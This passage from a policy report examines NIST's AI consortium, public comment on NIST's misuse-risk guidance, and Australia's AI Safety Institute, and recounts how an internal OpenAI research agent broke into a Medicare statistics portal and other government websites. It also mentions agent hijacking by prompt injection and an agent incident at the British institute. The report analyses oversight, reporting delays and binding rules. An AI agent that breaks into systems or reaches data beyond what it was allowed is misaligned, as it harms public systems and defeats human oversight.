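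Members lost a regular meeting with NIST staff on these questions, and a group that had to produce something about them. According to Oduro, the group was also meant to work on standards and on putting into practice NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations. NIST's founding notice had listed the study of how people "make sense of and engage with AI" among the consortium's tasks, and this group was the obvious place for it. Without the group, members had to raise discrimination in groups devoted to something else. They still had some grounds for doing so, because until March 2025 the members' agreement encouraged work on finding and correcting discriminatory behaviour in models.

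### What the members produced

Very little is known about the consortium's results. NIST had promised that its work would be "open and transparent", but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May 2026 that the agency had never published any records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. Membership had grown to more than 280. The members held their first plenary meeting in person in December 2024, and at least one group worked on chemical and biological security, since NIST later announced it was restarting that group.

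Members may have influenced NIST's guidance in private discussions. Outsiders cannot tell whose advice NIST took, and a charity that spent staff time on the consortium cannot easily show its supporters what it achieved there.

### The revised agreement

In early March 2025, NIST sent the members a new version of their agreement. *NIST Updates Instructions for AI Research, Removing "AI Safety" Focus* reports that the new version no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills NIST expected of members. NIST also removed the passage encouraging work on discrimination by gender or race, and the references to labelling AI-made content and tracing its origin. It now asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", and wanted testing tools that would strengthen America's global position in AI.

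Biometric Update described this as an instruction to scientists to remove the three terms from their objectives. The first description seems more accurate, since the agreement sets out what NIST wants from members, and a university could presumably keep studying fairness with other money. But the change was substantive, because ideological bias is much harder to test for than discrimination. A tester can look for discrimination by giving a model identical job applications under different names, but testing for ideological bias requires a neutral answer to compare against, and people disagree about what that would be. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, noted that the directive was reaching scientists at an agency that had long guarded its apolitical reputation.

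NIST's current invitation to new members omits seven of the 17 subjects in the 2023 notice: AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, socio-technical methods, red teaming, and how people and AI work together. NIST has added one subject, security vulnerabilities, and replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" in the subjects it kept. The omission of red teaming is surprising because it is a standard security method, though "security vulnerabilities" may be meant to cover it.

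### The consortium since May 2026

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, as the administration's AI Action Plan had recommended, and invited new members. It wanted the consortium to concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI systems. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. NIST expected work to resume "in earnest" in August, in six task groups which NIST described as follows:

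- The first writes early drafts of standards for testing AI systems, which then go to private standards bodies.
- A group on annotation helps to build tools for NIST's programme on assessing the risks and impacts of AI.
- Another collects gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation from many kinds of organisation.
- BENGAL, short for "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations", works with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks.
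- The documentation group writes templates for describing data sets, models and tests.
- The restarted group on chemical and biological security shares methods of measurement.

None of the six groups is about society or discrimination. BENGAL has "bias" in its name, but its purpose is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. Civil society has the most opportunity to contribute in the groups on annotation and evaluation methods, if NIST lets members raise social harms there.

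The amendment also allows members to describe their part in the consortium publicly only in a fixed statement, which includes a sentence that NIST does not endorse any product. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* tells members to make no further public statements about it, and to send opinion articles to NIST for clearance before publication. NIST has a good reason for part of this, since a company could otherwise advertise its membership as government approval. But the restriction also covers criticism, so a civil rights group that relies on public argument gives up much more by signing than a developer that can complain to officials privately about a task group's work.

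By October the consortium had lost about a third of the more than 280 members it had at its peak. Since the launch, the number of companies had fallen by 16 per cent and the number of non-profits other than universities by 39 per cent. Organisations on the first membership list but not the latest include Data & Society, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, UnidosUS, the AFL-CIO's institute and the education fund of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition.

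NIST does not say why they are no longer listed, so their absence does not show that the administration expelled them or that they left in protest. A member could have dropped out because it would not sign the amendment, had no staff to spare or was slow with the paperwork. Bank of America, Visa and Hugging Face are also gone from the list. Some advocacy groups remain, such as the National Fair Housing Alliance and Queer in AI, and Black in AI and the World Privacy Forum have joined since the launch. Newer company members include xAI and the arms makers Lockheed Martin and RTX.

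The consortium accepts letters of interest at any time, and NIST expects to review them about twice a year. NIST has dropped the promise of "open and transparent" work from its current invitation, which offers the full list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, only to members.

### What each side can offer

The large developers never depended on the consortium, because they could negotiate their own testing agreements, such as those in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Since the centre needs their unreleased models, they can bargain over when the testers get a model, which version they get and how long they have it, and they can also withdraw.

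Civil society groups have nothing comparable to withhold. They can offer knowledge, such as how a benefits office uses software and which applicants it wrongly turns down. They can also send comments, criticise the agency in the press or ask members of Congress to question it. This pressure can work, but it usually comes after officials and companies have settled the terms of a test, because the terms are confidential.

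A non-profit can get its own agreement if it has something the testers need. OpenMined, which makes software for working with confidential data, signed one to develop ways of evaluating AI without revealing the underlying data, models or test questions. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* mentions trade secrets and national security among the reasons for such secrecy. OpenMined got its agreement as a supplier of technology, so a tenants' organisation or trade union would have little chance of one on the same terms.

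### "Industry's primary point of contact"

When Howard Lutnick reformed the centre in June 2025, he called it industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Oduro contrasts this with the earlier institute, which was meant to work with universities and civil society to advance the science of AI safety. She admits that the earlier arrangement was far from equal, since the Commerce Department exists largely to serve business, and says that getting NIST to address bias and discrimination was an "uphill battle" under Biden too.

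The phrase is weaker evidence for her charge than she suggests. It means that companies can call one office instead of dealing with several agencies, and it does not stop that office from talking to anyone else. Other events support her charge better. NIST had already removed fairness from the members' agreement, and it later restricted what members could say. Lutnick also named no similar point of contact for the public.

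Defenders of the reform can reply that a centre focused on cyber attacks and weapons needs fewer partners. To find out whether a model can help make a nerve agent, testers need the model, a version without its filters, chemists with security clearance and a developer willing to fix the problems they find. A civil rights group can contribute little to that test, and consulting widely on its details could help someone build the weapon.

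This is a good answer for running a test, but a weaker one for deciding what to test and how much risk is acceptable. Developers have no special authority on those two questions, and they have money at stake in both. Even in cyber security, the people who bear the harm are often outsiders. In the British institute's July incident, for example, an outside software maintainer stopped the most serious attack. Such people could tell testers a lot about what to look for.

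The reply also depends on someone else dealing with the harms the centre leaves out. Oduro complains that research on discrimination loses attention and money when governments define AI risk as a threat to the state. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that decisions of such public consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". The centre could explain more of its decisions without admitting outsiders to classified tests, by publishing which risks it tests for and why. Oduro's criticism is therefore fair when applied to the centre's choice of priorities, but much less so when applied to its secret tests.

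### Grants and contracts

A government can also pay outside groups for research, as the British institute does. A grant covers the staff time that the American consortium expected members to provide, and researchers can work on their own question without first persuading a large group of companies. Grants could suit a group like Data & Society, because studying how an AI system affects people in a hospital or a job centre takes months of paid work but no access to an unreleased model. The funder still chooses the subjects, and a government that has lost interest in fairness is unlikely to pay for research on it. The American centre would also struggle to fund much outside work on its small budget.

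The other route is a contract with an independent evaluator. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular are all members of the consortium, but they influence developers mostly by testing models, which the consortium does not do. A contract can fix in advance what the evaluator will see, how many days it has and whether it may publish, and these terms matter more than a seat in a working group. An evaluator paid by the developer is in the same weak position as the auditors under the White House Accord. One paid by the government has less reason to please the developer, but it still needs the developer's permission to see the model, and officials could keep its report secret. Either kind of contract favours organisations that can attack a model or measure its abilities. A civil rights group would probably take part only as a subcontractor, unless the client asked for a test of discrimination.

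## American guidance opened to public comment

Organisations that have not joined the consortium can still send written comments when NIST drafts guidance. Commenting is free and requires no agreement, and NIST publishes the comments. Comments on the first draft of NIST's guidance on the misuse of powerful models, released in 2024, helped change the second draft in 2025, but NIST does not appear to have finalised it. In 2026 the American centre asked the public about the security of AI agents, and it launched a standards programme on the subject before the deadline for responses.

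### From notice to revised text

A consultation begins with a notice in the Federal Register, the American government's official journal. NIST's *Request for Comments on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024), published on 8 August, gave the address of the draft, a deadline of 9 September and five optional questions. The institute asked, for example, what practical difficulties developers would face and how the guidance could better reflect the different ways of releasing a model. People could also comment on anything else in the draft.

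NIST promised to post all relevant comments that arrived on time. It refused to accept any in confidence, so a company could not support its argument with trade secrets without making them public.

An agency can also issue a request for information before publishing drafts, as NIST (2023) did on 21 December 2023 for several documents that President Biden's executive order required. It then invited comments on the drafts, which NIST (2024) described as "informed by" the answers. Three documents in the series were final by the end of July 2024, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

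The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires an agency making a binding rule to publish a proposal, consider the comments and explain its decision. A court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored a significant objection. These requirements do not cover general statements of policy or guidance that companies are free to disregard, so the act does not require NIST to answer comments on its voluntary guidance, explain why it rejected them or finish the document.

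### The first draft and its critics

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2024) was the American institute's first guidance document. A dual-use foundation model is a general-purpose model that could seriously endanger security or public health, such as by helping a non-expert make a chemical weapon.

The draft set seven objectives for developers, who should anticipate misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, release the model only when the risk is under control, watch for misuse afterwards, and tell the public how they do all this. For each objective, NIST recommended practices and listed records that a developer could share as evidence.

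Many commenters objected to the treatment of *open models*, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can't withdraw such a model and can hardly monitor its use, so advice that relies on doing both seems to count against open release. TechFreedom, a think tank generally sceptical of technology regulation, complained of restrictions "unduly stricter" than those on systems with a similar balance of benefits and risks. A researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center (2024) was disappointed to see open-source AI treated as "something of an inconvenient afterthought". Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, wanted guidance that would also suit open-source projects and universities.

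TechFreedom wanted NIST to consider *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond what attackers can already do with other tools. A model's explanation of how to make a poison adds little risk if a library book explains it just as well. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the software trade association SIIA, also suggested a marginal risk framework. They thought the draft paid too little attention to companies other than the original developer.

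Stanford HAI (2024), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, supported the draft but wanted more detail. Its researchers thought the request for "a methodological description" of each test was too vague, because developers might leave out details that others would need to repeat it. They cited a finding that only three of 14 major developers ran evaluations for intentional harm that outsiders could reproduce.

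Others thought the draft covered too little. *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), by MIRI, a research group concerned with extreme risks from AI, called for later guidance on accidents and on models that do not behave as their makers intend.

### The two drafts side by side

NIST released the second draft on 15 January 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* credits feedback from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. The main changes it lists include coverage of marginal risk, open models and the supply chain, and new appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber attacks. The table compares four passages that commenters wanted NIST to change.

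| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 | Who had asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk | Compare the model's help with an attacker's "alternative resources" | The guidance as a whole applies to marginal risk | TechFreedom; Abbate and Lekas |
| Open models | Consider when it is appropriate to publish the weights | Consider offering the model online before publishing the weights; collect reports of misuse afterwards | TechFreedom; Mozilla; Mercatus Center |
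| Organisations other than the developer | Mentioned, but "not the focus" | A new section with advice for eight groups, from cloud providers to the public | Abbate and Lekas; Stanford HAI |
| Describing a test | "in enough detail to reproduce it" | The same phrase, with five examples of what to describe | Stanford HAI |

NIST had already told developers to compare a model with the tools available to an attacker, so the change on marginal risk is smaller than it looks. But *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) makes this comparison part of the document's scope. A developer could now argue that the guidance hardly concerns a dangerous model if similar ones are already available. This is reasonable for one model, but the comparison becomes more lenient with every release, so ten models in a row could add a lot of risk even if each adds only a little.

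Supporters of open models got some practical advice and a friendlier tone. NIST added "(if necessary)" to the title of the objective on protecting a model from theft, though the text of the first draft already included that condition. It kept the warning that developers have very few options once they have published the weights. TechFreedom had wanted NIST to mark which practices apply to open models and which to closed ones, but NIST did not do this systematically. Stanford HAI had asked for an explicit statement that the guidance should not discourage open release unless there was evidence of marginal risk, but the main text of the second draft does not include one.

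NIST also made changes that its announcement does not list:

- The first draft told developers to set a threshold of unacceptable risk for each kind of misuse and suggested that they document it. The second refers only in general terms to an organisation's "risk tolerances".
- The first draft wanted independent outside experts to attack the safeguards. In the second, independence is one of several factors to consider when choosing the attackers.
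- NIST had recommended giving information about risk management to independent people who could hold the developer to account, for example by publicising its failings. It dropped this recommendation.
- If the risk remained too high, a developer was originally to consider whether to modify, delay or cancel a release. The later text mentions only modifying or delaying it.

These changes make the guidance easier for developers to follow, but they also make it harder for outsiders to hold developers to it. Thresholds set in advance are especially useful to outsiders, who can compare them with what a company later releases. NIST kept some strong advice, such as halting development if a dangerous model cannot be adequately protected from theft.

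Some requests had little or no effect. The second draft still excludes accidental harm. In its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft*, the AI policy think tank IAPS had proposed reorganising the objectives to follow a model's life cycle, from before training to the aftermath of an incident. NIST kept seven objectives in much the same order and added a diagram placing them in the life cycle.

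### What a match can prove

One can trace a comment's influence by comparing the two drafts and searching the earlier comments for requests that resemble each change. A resemblance is stronger evidence if the wording is distinctive, and weaker if many people made the same request or the agency was already considering the change.

Stanford HAI's comment on describing tests is the best evidence that public comments changed the guidance. It asked NIST to list elements "such as data collection, preprocessing, prompts, inference parameters, evaluator models". The second draft lists the same five items in the same order, so NIST almost certainly took them from Stanford, unless another commenter supplied the same list. Stanford also wanted developers to release test code and data where possible, but NIST did not add that to the passage.

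The new section on the supply chain is much weaker evidence of commenters' influence. Commenters asked for it, but NIST had already asked in its August 2024 notice how the guidance could help organisations across the supply chain work together, so it may have planned the section before it received any comments. Marginal risk is an intermediate case, because the idea was in the first draft but several commenters wanted NIST to emphasise it more.

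Some commenters also suggest that they influenced the guidance. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI, says NIST "adopted many of our recommendations". The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) more cautiously welcomes changes "aligned with our earlier feedback". Advocacy groups have good reason to tell supporters that their work succeeded, and neither statement shows that NIST would have written something different without the group's comments.

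Published comments are also an incomplete record of who tried to influence the text. Developers with testing agreements could talk to the institute's staff directly, and consortium members had their own meetings. If NIST dropped the risk thresholds because of such a conversation, the comments would not show it.

### A guide without a final version

Trump revoked Biden's executive order five days after NIST released the second draft. The order had been one of the draft's legal foundations, but NIST kept the consultation open until 15 March 2025. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security were among those that commented.

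NIST does not appear to have published a final version since then. The timeline kept by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules worldwide, ends with the close of the second consultation. NIST has not publicly explained the delay. The centre changed its name and priorities in June 2025, which may be part of the reason, although the misuse of models for cyber attacks and weapons remained among its main subjects.

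A developer can follow a draft as easily as a final text, since both are voluntary. The delay matters more to customers and lawmakers, who could more easily demand compliance with a finished NIST document. It also matters to the people who commented in the second round, because without a revised text they cannot tell whether NIST took their advice.

### The AI Action Plan

The consultation on Trump's AI Action Plan closed on the same day as the comment period for the second draft. The White House had published its request for information on 6 February 2025 and received more than 10,000 comments. The comments covered all of federal AI policy, of which government testing was a small part.

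Anthropic asked the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build on its agreements with developers. It also wanted NIST to develop tests for national security risks with the intelligence and defence agencies. OpenAI proposed a single "front door" for companies dealing with the federal government, possibly a redesigned AI Safety Institute. Companies would cooperate voluntarily and receive relief from state laws on frontier models. Google also wanted federal policy to override state rules on frontier models, and favoured market-led technical standards, which the Commerce Department would promote internationally.

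The White House's July 2025 plan most closely matches Anthropic's requests. The centre remained, and its tasks included testing frontier models with their developers and building national security evaluations with other agencies. OpenAI's "front door" resembles the "primary point of contact" the commerce secretary had announced in June. Google's interest in standards also fits the centre's new name and tasks, but NIST had worked on standards long before Google asked for them.

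None of this proves that the companies' comments shaped the plan. Anthropic had asked the government to continue something that already existed, and an administration worried about China and cyber attacks had its own reasons to continue it. The three companies also had other ways to reach the White House. The evidence would be stronger if officials had adopted an unusual proposal from a single commenter, as NIST seems to have done with Stanford's list.

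### Questions about AI agents

The centre, by then called CAISI, asked for public comment on the security of AI agents in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published on 8 January with a deadline of 9 March. The questions covered new security threats, technical controls, testing methods, safeguards during use and research priorities, according to CDO Magazine (2026). One of the threats was hijacking, in which an attacker takes over someone else's agent, for example by prompt injection.

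The respondents included developers, researchers, industry coalitions and advocacy groups. Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues (2026) wrote *CRA and CCC's Response to the Notice of Request for Information* on behalf of an association of more than 270 computing research organisations. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, argued that people and companies would adopt agents more readily if developers first dealt with deeper problems of security and trustworthiness.

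Respondents disagreed about whether the centre was asking the right questions. Anthropic called the request well-timed and its questions urgent. The Box Commons, a small group building a credential system for agents, called the focus on security "dangerously incomplete" in its *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026). The group argued that a technically secure agent can still cause catastrophic harm through its own behaviour, and wanted the centre to treat behavioural safety as a separate subject. It has an interest in this change, which would create demand for credentials.

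The British institute's incident of July 2026 supports part of The Box Commons' argument, because no attacker had hijacked the agents involved. But The Box Commons went too far in claiming that "no infrastructure control" would prevent such behaviour, since the limits on internet access that the institute later promised are an infrastructure control.

That spring the centre published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which reports wide agreement that agents create new security threats and that security concerns are slowing their adoption. Respondents also largely agreed that basic cyber security principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. The abstract does not give the number of respondents or mention any disagreement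 over the centre's focus.

This summary is more than NIST had to provide, and it helps people who have no time to read the individual comments. It would be even more useful if the centre explained which suggestions it intended to follow.

The centre launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, almost three weeks before the deadline for responses, according to FDD's *Eyeing China’s Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026). ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the initiative's three parts. The centre will support industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies, encourage open-source protocols for agents, and promote research on agents' security and identity.

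Answers that arrived in March, including any that questioned the need for industry-led standards, came too late to influence the decision to launch the initiative or the choice of its three parts, but they could still influence the guidelines and research that follow. The centre and NIST also asked for views in other ways that spring, including virtual listening sessions on barriers to adopting AI and a paper on how to identify agents.

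### Who comments and who does not

Anyone may comment, but a useful comment takes time and expertise. Stanford HAI's response to AI 800-1 had 28 footnotes and referred to individual lines of the draft. The known commenters on that draft were mostly trade associations, think tanks, university researchers and advocacy groups with professional staff. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024), a public interest group, commented.

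Businesses also have more to gain from commenting. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised institutions to comment early on AI agents because they might help shape standards before those standards affect government purchasing and supervision. A bank can easily justify paying a lawyer to do that, but someone whose data an agent might leak has a much smaller stake in any one standard, even if millions of people are in the same position.

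The wording of an agency's questions can further limit who responds. CDO Magazine reports that the centre asked for examples and recommendations based on people's "experience developing and deploying AI agent systems". A volunteer open-source maintainer who has to deal with malicious code from an agent has relevant experience but does not fit that description. NIST could ask such people directly what happened to them and what would have helped. It could also accept short accounts by telephone or at public meetings and summarise them alongside the technical comments.

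The halt to publication has made informed comment harder since June 2026. People advising the centre on testing agents would benefit from knowing how often agents fail its tests and which safeguards work. Developers at least have their own test results, but other commenters lack these and cannot compare the centre's guidance with its findings to see whether the recommended measures work.

Officials stopped the publication of model assessments, but NIST could still hold consultations and publish comments. NIST could reduce the imbalance without revealing secret tests by publishing general findings with each new draft, such as the most common ways agents fail. It could also add a table of the main requests from the previous round, with its reasons for accepting or rejecting each one. Commenters could then see how NIST had handled those requests without comparing drafts line by line.

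## Australia: from consultation on binding rules to a new institute

In 2023 and 2024 the Australian government consulted on whether AI needed binding rules, whereas NIST sought comments on voluntary guidance. The government then set binding rules aside and, in November 2025, announced an AI safety institute without legal powers. In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal, and ministers now plan to introduce binding rules.

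### The discussion paper of 2023

The industry department consulted on a discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, from 1 June to 4 August 2023, according to the Australian Government's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia consultation*. iTnews' *Federal govt opens submissions over safe use of AI* reports that the paper described existing rules in Australia and abroad, identified possible gaps and set out options for filling them. The department asked for views on all three.

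The Department of Industry, Science and Resources received over 500 submissions, more than a fifth of them from individuals. Another 345 people attended online town halls, and over 200 took part in roundtables. Participation was broad for a technical subject, and much broader than the known response to NIST's misuse guidance. But the participants chose to take part, so their views are not a measure of public opinion.

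The law firm HSF Kramer (2023) reported that businesses disagreed about how the government should regulate AI. Researchers in privacy and public law argued in their *Discussion Paper Submission* that existing regulatory frameworks "will need to evolve". The legal researchers Greenleaf, Mowbray and Chung (2023) went further in *Safe and Responsible AI*, asking for continuous oversight of generative AI.

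In January 2024 the Australian Government accepted that existing rules did not fully address the risks. Its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* also lists low trust and regulatory uncertainty among the barriers to using AI. Supporters of new rules could use this finding to argue that rules create trust, and opponents could use it to argue that a long debate over a new law adds to the uncertainty.

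### Ten guardrails, then a change of plan

In September 2024 the department published a proposals paper on mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. The paper proposed ten duties for organisations that develop or use such systems, including testing, human oversight, record-keeping and a way for people to challenge a decision. The department asked how to define high risk and whether the duties should cover general-purpose models. It also asked whether to amend existing laws one by one, pass a framework law to guide those amendments, or pass a single AI act.

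The last question mattered for enforcement because a single act could have created a new regulator, while amendments would have left each existing regulator in charge of its own field.

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing work on the guardrails until reviews had established where existing law fell short. It thought AI-specific rules should be a last resort because they could hold back investment and productivity.

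The National AI Plan of 2 December 2025 largely followed this approach, leaving out the general guardrails and relying on existing law. *Keep Australians safe*, a part of the plan from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, keeps each regulator responsible for AI harms in its own field, with advice from a new AI safety institute. Much of the rest of the plan concerned data centres, skills and productivity. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, put "capturing the economic opportunities of AI" first when describing it, as quoted in Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* (2025).

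### An institute inside the industry department

Ayres had announced the institute a week earlier, on 25 November. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of ministerial briefings obtained under freedom of information law, calls the institute "a key element of Australia's regulatory approach". A later briefing in the set says it "is not a compliance or enforcement body" and "has no statutory powers".

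The institute is a branch of the industry department, and its staff are ordinary public servants. The government gave it A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, and A$7.9 million a year after that. The first sum averages a little over US$5 million a year at the exchange rate of late 2026, about half the American centre's budget.

The *About us* page of Australia's AI Safety Institute lists three goals: to analyse and test new AI models and applications, to help regulators and agencies respond to risks and harms, and to shape safe development and international governance in Australia's interests. The department planned four teams for this work, one each to track new risks, test models, advise agencies, and follow what regulators do about the risks the team passes on to them. This last task is useful because a danger such as an AI agent misusing a customer's data may involve several regulators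 without clearly being any one's responsibility, although the team can only report that a regulator has not acted.

The National AI Centre, another government body, turns the institute's findings into guidance for businesses and citizens; the institute does not advise the public directly. The centre also promotes the use of AI, so most companies receive the institute's warnings through an office with a different main purpose.

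The department expected the institute to start operating in April 2026 and to have its own equipment for testing frontier models by the end of that month. By late 2026 the institute had technical specialists and was working with CSIRO, the national science agency, and the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security. The specific tests the institute describes on its page are the international network's joint exercises.

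It also has memorandums of understanding with frontier developers. On the page, it does not name the developers or say whether the memorandums give it access to models before release, how long it may test them, or what it may publish.

### How much of this came from the consultations

Some of the institute's tasks match earlier requests. Greenleaf and his colleagues wanted continuous oversight, and the institute monitors AI continuously, though it cannot correct what it finds. Its first two goals more closely match a request from a different consultation, on cyber security law. *Cyber Security Legislative Package*, a civil society submission, had asked for an Australian institute "to evaluate AI models and inform policymakers".

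But it also summarises what the British and American institutes already did, so the match is weak evidence of who persuaded the government. Australia had joined the international network in 2024, before it had its own institute. The briefing for ministers presented the announcement as a way to reaffirm Australia's commitments from the summits in Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. The department planned to start raising awareness among businesses and academics only after the announcement. They could still influence the institute's work then, but ministers had already decided to create an institute without powers.

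The government dropped the 2024 proposal for general binding duties after the Productivity Commission recommended a pause, and that advice is the most likely single reason. Ministers also wanted American developers to invest in Australia. The effect of lobbying is hard to judge because companies and ministers wanted some of the same things anyway. The companies did not get everything they wanted, since the government refused to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from copyright law when they train models, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report based on Reuters.

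Consultation probably did more to keep AI risk on the government's agenda than to decide the institute's form. It also left people with different ideas of what the institute could do. In techpartner.news' *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance*, Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions welcomed the government's commitment to an institute able to "hold developers accountable to Australian law". The plan encouraged this reading by stating that the institute's advice would help "to ensure AI companies are compliant". But holding developers accountable requires a regulator with a suitable law, and Australia had none for the training of frontier models.

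### The break-in at the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It was an internal model without the usual safeguards of a public one. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information.

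Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed the breach, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages presented to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

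The delay therefore had three parts, each with a different remedy.

| Period | Length | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days | Live monitoring of agents by the developer |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 days | A legal duty to report promptly |
| From the email to the institute | 9 days | Clearer procedures inside government |

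The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the government formally heard of the breach, according to Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the breach by then, but ministers did not learn of it through their high-level contact with the company.

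OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman had declined to appear. Kwon called the breach "not super sophisticated", which suggests that the agent's methods were simple and the portal's defences weak. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before informing people, and had since learned that it was better to inform them early.

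Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. By then, OpenAI agents had reached data on at least five federal and state government websites. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian case. The committee had no independent way to check either company's search.

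In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon says OpenAI tried to find a standard for "our voluntary actions". He said the company would support a legal duty to disclose incidents because it would set clear expectations. OpenAI now monitors models live during training, and it told the New South Wales government within 48 hours about another break-in.

### What the institute could have done

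No public information suggests that the institute knew about the agent before September. The institute could not have learned much from testing OpenAI's products, because the agent was an unreleased model with fewer safeguards, running inside the company. Even a thorough pre-deployment assessment would probably have come too late, since the harm happened during development.

A voluntary agreement could in principle have covered internal models and incident reports. Without one, the institute could not require OpenAI to report the breach or demand the agent's records. Even with an agreement, it could not have fined the company or ordered it to stop a training run. The institute was among the agencies that carried out a rapid review of the incident afterwards, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

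The institute was only a few months old and had never been meant to police developers, so it would be unfair to call this its failure. The incident is better evidence against the larger plan for existing regulators to act on the institute's advice, because neither the institute nor the regulators had anything to act on until OpenAI decided to write.

The 2024 guardrails might not have helped either. The department designed them mainly for AI in high-risk settings such as recruitment or health care, and a research agent inside an American laboratory fits that description poorly. A duty to report foreign incidents that affect Australian systems would have been more useful than most of the ten guardrails.

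### The turn to binding rules

The joint parliamentary committee that had questioned Kwon wrote to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, on 12 October. It wanted independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted to require developers that trained models in Australia to give security agencies early access to them, as Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports.

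On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review and announced mandatory safeguards and a new AI safety regulator. Companies would have to report incidents quickly and allow independent checks of their models, and the regulator could impose "significant penalties". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government will consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm from their models. OpenAI is not expected to face a penalty.

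None of this is law yet, and the government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. It has not published the full review. The recommendation on reporting is only that ministers "consider" making it compulsory, so the announcement went further than the advice.

Officials said that the institute would carry out the independent assessments, while ČT24 and Head Topics report that the regulator would. Both could be true if the regulator orders a test and the institute runs it. That would involve the institute more closely in enforcement, and developers might then be less candid with it, which is also a risk in South Korea. The committee suggested a partial remedy in its final report, published in November. Regulators could not penalise a company using information from compulsory incident reports, but they could still investigate independently and penalise it on other evidence, as Piper Alderman explains.

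The committee also wants outside evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. Developers that train models abroad could meet this requirement through the network of safety institutes. Australia would then not need to place staff in every American laboratory, but this depends on institutes accepting one another's assessments, which they do not yet do. The committee also asked for more money for the Australian institute, which would help it compete for specialists. Prins Ralson, who heads the professional body for Australian technology workers, asked where those people were in the government's plan.

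### Can an institute replace binding rules?

The case for relying on existing law and an advisory institute is stronger than the Medicare incident suggests. Discrimination law applies to a bank whether it uses a model or a clerk. Regulators already know how to investigate banks but lack technical knowledge, which an institute can supply at low cost. The government can then change the law where a gap appears, without first defining "high-risk AI" for the whole economy. Australia is also a small market, and a developer might withhold a product rather than meet demanding rules that apply only there. On this view, the system worked in 2026, when a new kind of incident exposed a gap, did only minor direct damage, and led ministers to propose a specific remedy within two months of learning of it.

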